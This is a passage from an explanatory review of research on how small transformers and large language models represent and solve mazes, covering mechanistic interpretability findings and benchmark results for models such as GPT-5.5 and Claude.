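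To find these stored connections, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a maze solver's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. In one maze solver, nearly every connection had its own feature. The researchers then switched on the feature for a connection that wasn't in the list. In their example, the maze solver wrote a route through the new opening, although the text still described a wall there.

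Switching features off worked less well than switching them on. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. A simpler reason may be that the connection is still in the input when its feature is off, so later layers could read it from there.

The other network provides no evidence about this difference. All of its removal tests failed, but only because they required longer lists, which the network couldn't handle even before any edit. Adding a connection worked in 35% of cases.

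### From connections to a route

Changing the map changes the route, but Spies and colleagues don't explain how the network computes the route from the map. The most detailed account of that step comes from an easier task. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on trees of 16 nodes in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024). It receives the connections, the root and a goal at the end of a branch, and writes the path from root to goal. It was right on 99.7% of new trees.

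The network works backwards from the goal:

1. The first layer joins the two ends of each connection, much as in the maze solvers, and copies the goal to the position where the network will write its next step.
2. Each later layer finds the connection that leads to the last node reached and adds that node's parent, so five layers can climb five levels.
3. For longer paths, other positions in the text hold pieces of path worked out at the same time. If one piece runs from B to the goal and another from A to B, the network joins them at B.
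4. If this isn't enough, the network favours children that have children of their own. This is like dead-end filling that goes only one step deep.

To test the climbing, the researchers replaced an attention head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. For paths of up to five steps, the network did almost as well as before. They also replaced the activity at the positions holding the extra pieces of path. This had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away, hardly any at five, and a large effect beyond that.

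These are strong tests, but the task avoids the hard part of a maze, which is choosing between branches. Every connection has a direction and every node has one parent, so the climb never reaches a fork. The connections in the maze solvers' lists have no direction, so a network working backwards from the goal would have to choose a branch at every junction or follow all of them at once.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes a network that follows many branches. For each point in a graph, it stores the set of points reachable from there and merges these sets from layer to layer, so the distance it can search grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine which points are connected if no two of them are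 more than 3ᴸ steps apart. The longest route in a perfect maze of 5 by 5 cells has 24 steps, so three layers would be enough.

But in a perfect maze every cell is reachable from every other, so reachability alone can't determine which way to turn. The network would need to compute which cells it can reach through each passage without passing back through the current cell. Nobody seems to have shown that a maze-trained transformer does this.

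Ye and colleagues also found that a network trained on graphs within its range tends to learn the real algorithm, while one trained on larger graphs tends to learn a shortcut based on how many connections each point has. The training mazes similarly affected what Knutson and colleagues' networks learned.

Evidence from networks that work on images is harder to interpret. *TACIT* (2026) reports that the start, middle and end of the route appeared at the same moment in all 20 mazes examined. The paper treats this as ruling out a step-by-step search, but it doesn't, because a breadth-first search also has no route to draw until it reaches the goal.

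In *One Model, Two Roles* (2026), another maze-solving network solved only 1.6% of mazes when researchers restricted part of its attention to neighbouring cells. The network seems to need information from farther away, although such a drastic change might also disrupt it in other ways.

### Language models on grid mazes

A large language model can also receive a maze as text, but it learned from general writing rather than from solved mazes. If it built the same map from any description, the way the maze is written should matter little. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* tested this with a list of connections and a grid of characters. These are the scores on 50 mazes of 5 by 5 cells when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning:

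| Model | List of connections | Character grid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 34% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% |

The paper concludes that the models rely on habits tied to one format, but the grid scores are oddly similar. In mazes of 7 by 7 cells, Gemini scored 80% with the list, but both it and GPT-5-mini scored 16% on the grid. At 9 by 9, Gemini scored 14% on the grid and GPT-5-mini scored 12%. Such different models are unlikely to fail about equally often by coincidence, so something in the grid version or its scoring may have limited them all. The mazes contained loops, which can create more than one valid route, but an answer counted only if it matched one particular route.

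A separate benchmark avoids the problem of multiple routes by using perfect mazes. Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, tested three older models, including GPT-4o, on 1,050 of them. The models did best when given the maze as a list of open cells and far worse when given a picture. Even with the list, they almost never wrote a complete correct route at 10 by 10 cells, but on much larger mazes they still correctly answered 30 to 75% of single questions, such as which way is open. Guessing gives 25% on most of the questions and 50% on one, so the lower end of that range is poor.

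The researchers then let an ordinary program walk the corridors and asked the model for a decision only at junctions. This raised GPT-4o's success rate by up to 92 percentage points on medium-sized mazes, but the model failed again at 30 by 30. Much of the difficulty therefore came from keeping track of a long route. *GraphWalk* (2026) supports this. Its models failed on 10 by 10 mazes when given the whole maze as text, but found routes when they could look up one place at a time.

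A model that can look up where it has been can still navigate badly. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), GPT-4o Mini did worse than a random walker, although its prompt contained all its earlier moves and observations. *MazeEval* (2025) also gives models their full history, and stops a run when the model has visited the same cell ten times. Every failed run ended this way. In a perfect maze, an exact wall follower visits no cell more than four times before it reaches the goal, so ten visits to one cell would rule out exact wall following.

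Stronger models do much better, and some of them write out their search. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models pictures of mazes of up to 13 by 13 cells. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, solved 96 out of 100, but only 15 when it could not reason before answering. In its visible reasoning, Claude first copied the picture into a text grid and then tried out routes. The copying was the weak point. When given a correct text grid at the same low reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90 mazes instead of 31, and Sonnet 4.6 solved 80 instead of 2.

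Rodríguez Salgado calls the method breadth-first search in prose. The printed example looks more like trial and error, because the model follows one route, hits a wall, backs up and tries another, then compares the lengths of the routes it has found. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is indirect, mainly that it needs many words of reasoning and runs out of room on some long routes.

These results are weak evidence against a stored map. A model may fail on pictures because it copies the walls incorrectly, even if it could use a correct map well. The small maze solvers do have a map, but they can process only the format they were trained on. A model that writes the maze out as text may have less need to store it internally. To settle this, someone would have to look for the same connections inside one model under two formats, and then change them, as Spies and colleagues did.

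Nobody seems to have asked a language model which rule it follows and then scored its turns against that rule. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* came close, asking models to give a route and then explain their strategy, but it reports only how often the routes were right. Rodríguez Salgado told models to trace the route by eye and not to write a grid or search, but Sonnet 4.6 listed the walls row by row anyway. This shows that a model's method can differ from the one in its instructions, but it compares the instructions with the model's written reasoning, not with its moves.

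If a model sees only nearby walls and moves one step at a time, one could test it in the T-maze and its mirror image to compare its stated rule directly with its moves.
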